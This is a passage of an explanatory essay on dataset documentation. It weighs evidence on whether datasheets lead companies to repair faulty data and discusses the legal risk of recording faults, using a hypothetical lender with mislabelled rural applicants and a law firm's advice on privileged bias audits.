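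These obstacles suggest that empty documentation often results from how a company treats the people who write it. Abolishing the form would not give an engineer the authority to delay a launch. Still, only eight of the 37 proposals included their own evidence of how they worked. Winecoff and Bogen also chose publications for their relevance, so the review can't show how often documentation leads to change. Boyd's small experiment is encouraging because people with a datasheet were more likely to raise an ethical issue, but it doesn't show that datasheets lead to repaired datasets.

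The criticism seems right about companies that reward staff for completing forms. An examiner can check for this by counting how many of the faults a company recorded more than a year ago it has since repaired or dealt with by restricting the data. If most are still open and the data is still in use, recording them has changed little. A company could improve this figure by recording only faults that are easy to repair, which is another reason to compare the records with the data.

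### Whether written faults create legal risk

A rejected rural applicant who sued the lender could cite the lender's datasheet as proof that it knew about the wrong labels. Fear of such lawsuits is reasonable, and it can lead staff to write vague datasheets or none at all.

One response is to have lawyers direct the search for faults. DLA Piper, a law firm that sells such services, suggests that New York employers consider a "privileged review" of their bias audits with outside counsel. Legal privilege lets a client keep certain communications with its lawyers out of court. This can help a company discuss a problem frankly before deciding what to do, but in US law privilege generally doesn't protect the underlying facts. The wrong labels would still be in the lender's file, and an opposing expert could find them by comparing the file with the repayment histories.

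A privileged review is also poor evidence for anyone outside the company, because a buyer can't check a report it isn't allowed to read, and the company may lose the privilege by sharing it. DLA Piper itself advises employers to keep clear records of their tools, audits and notices to candidates in case a regulator asks for them.

The lender faces more risk if it knows about a fault and does nothing. A datasheet that lists the incorrect labels, restricts their use and sets a repair date would help show that the lender acted responsibly, if it kept to the plan. Without that record, it might keep rejecting reliable borrowers and face more claims later. A claimant could still use the datasheet to prove harm that occurred before the repair. Regulators could make honest records less risky by reducing penalties for companies that find, report and promptly repair their own faults.
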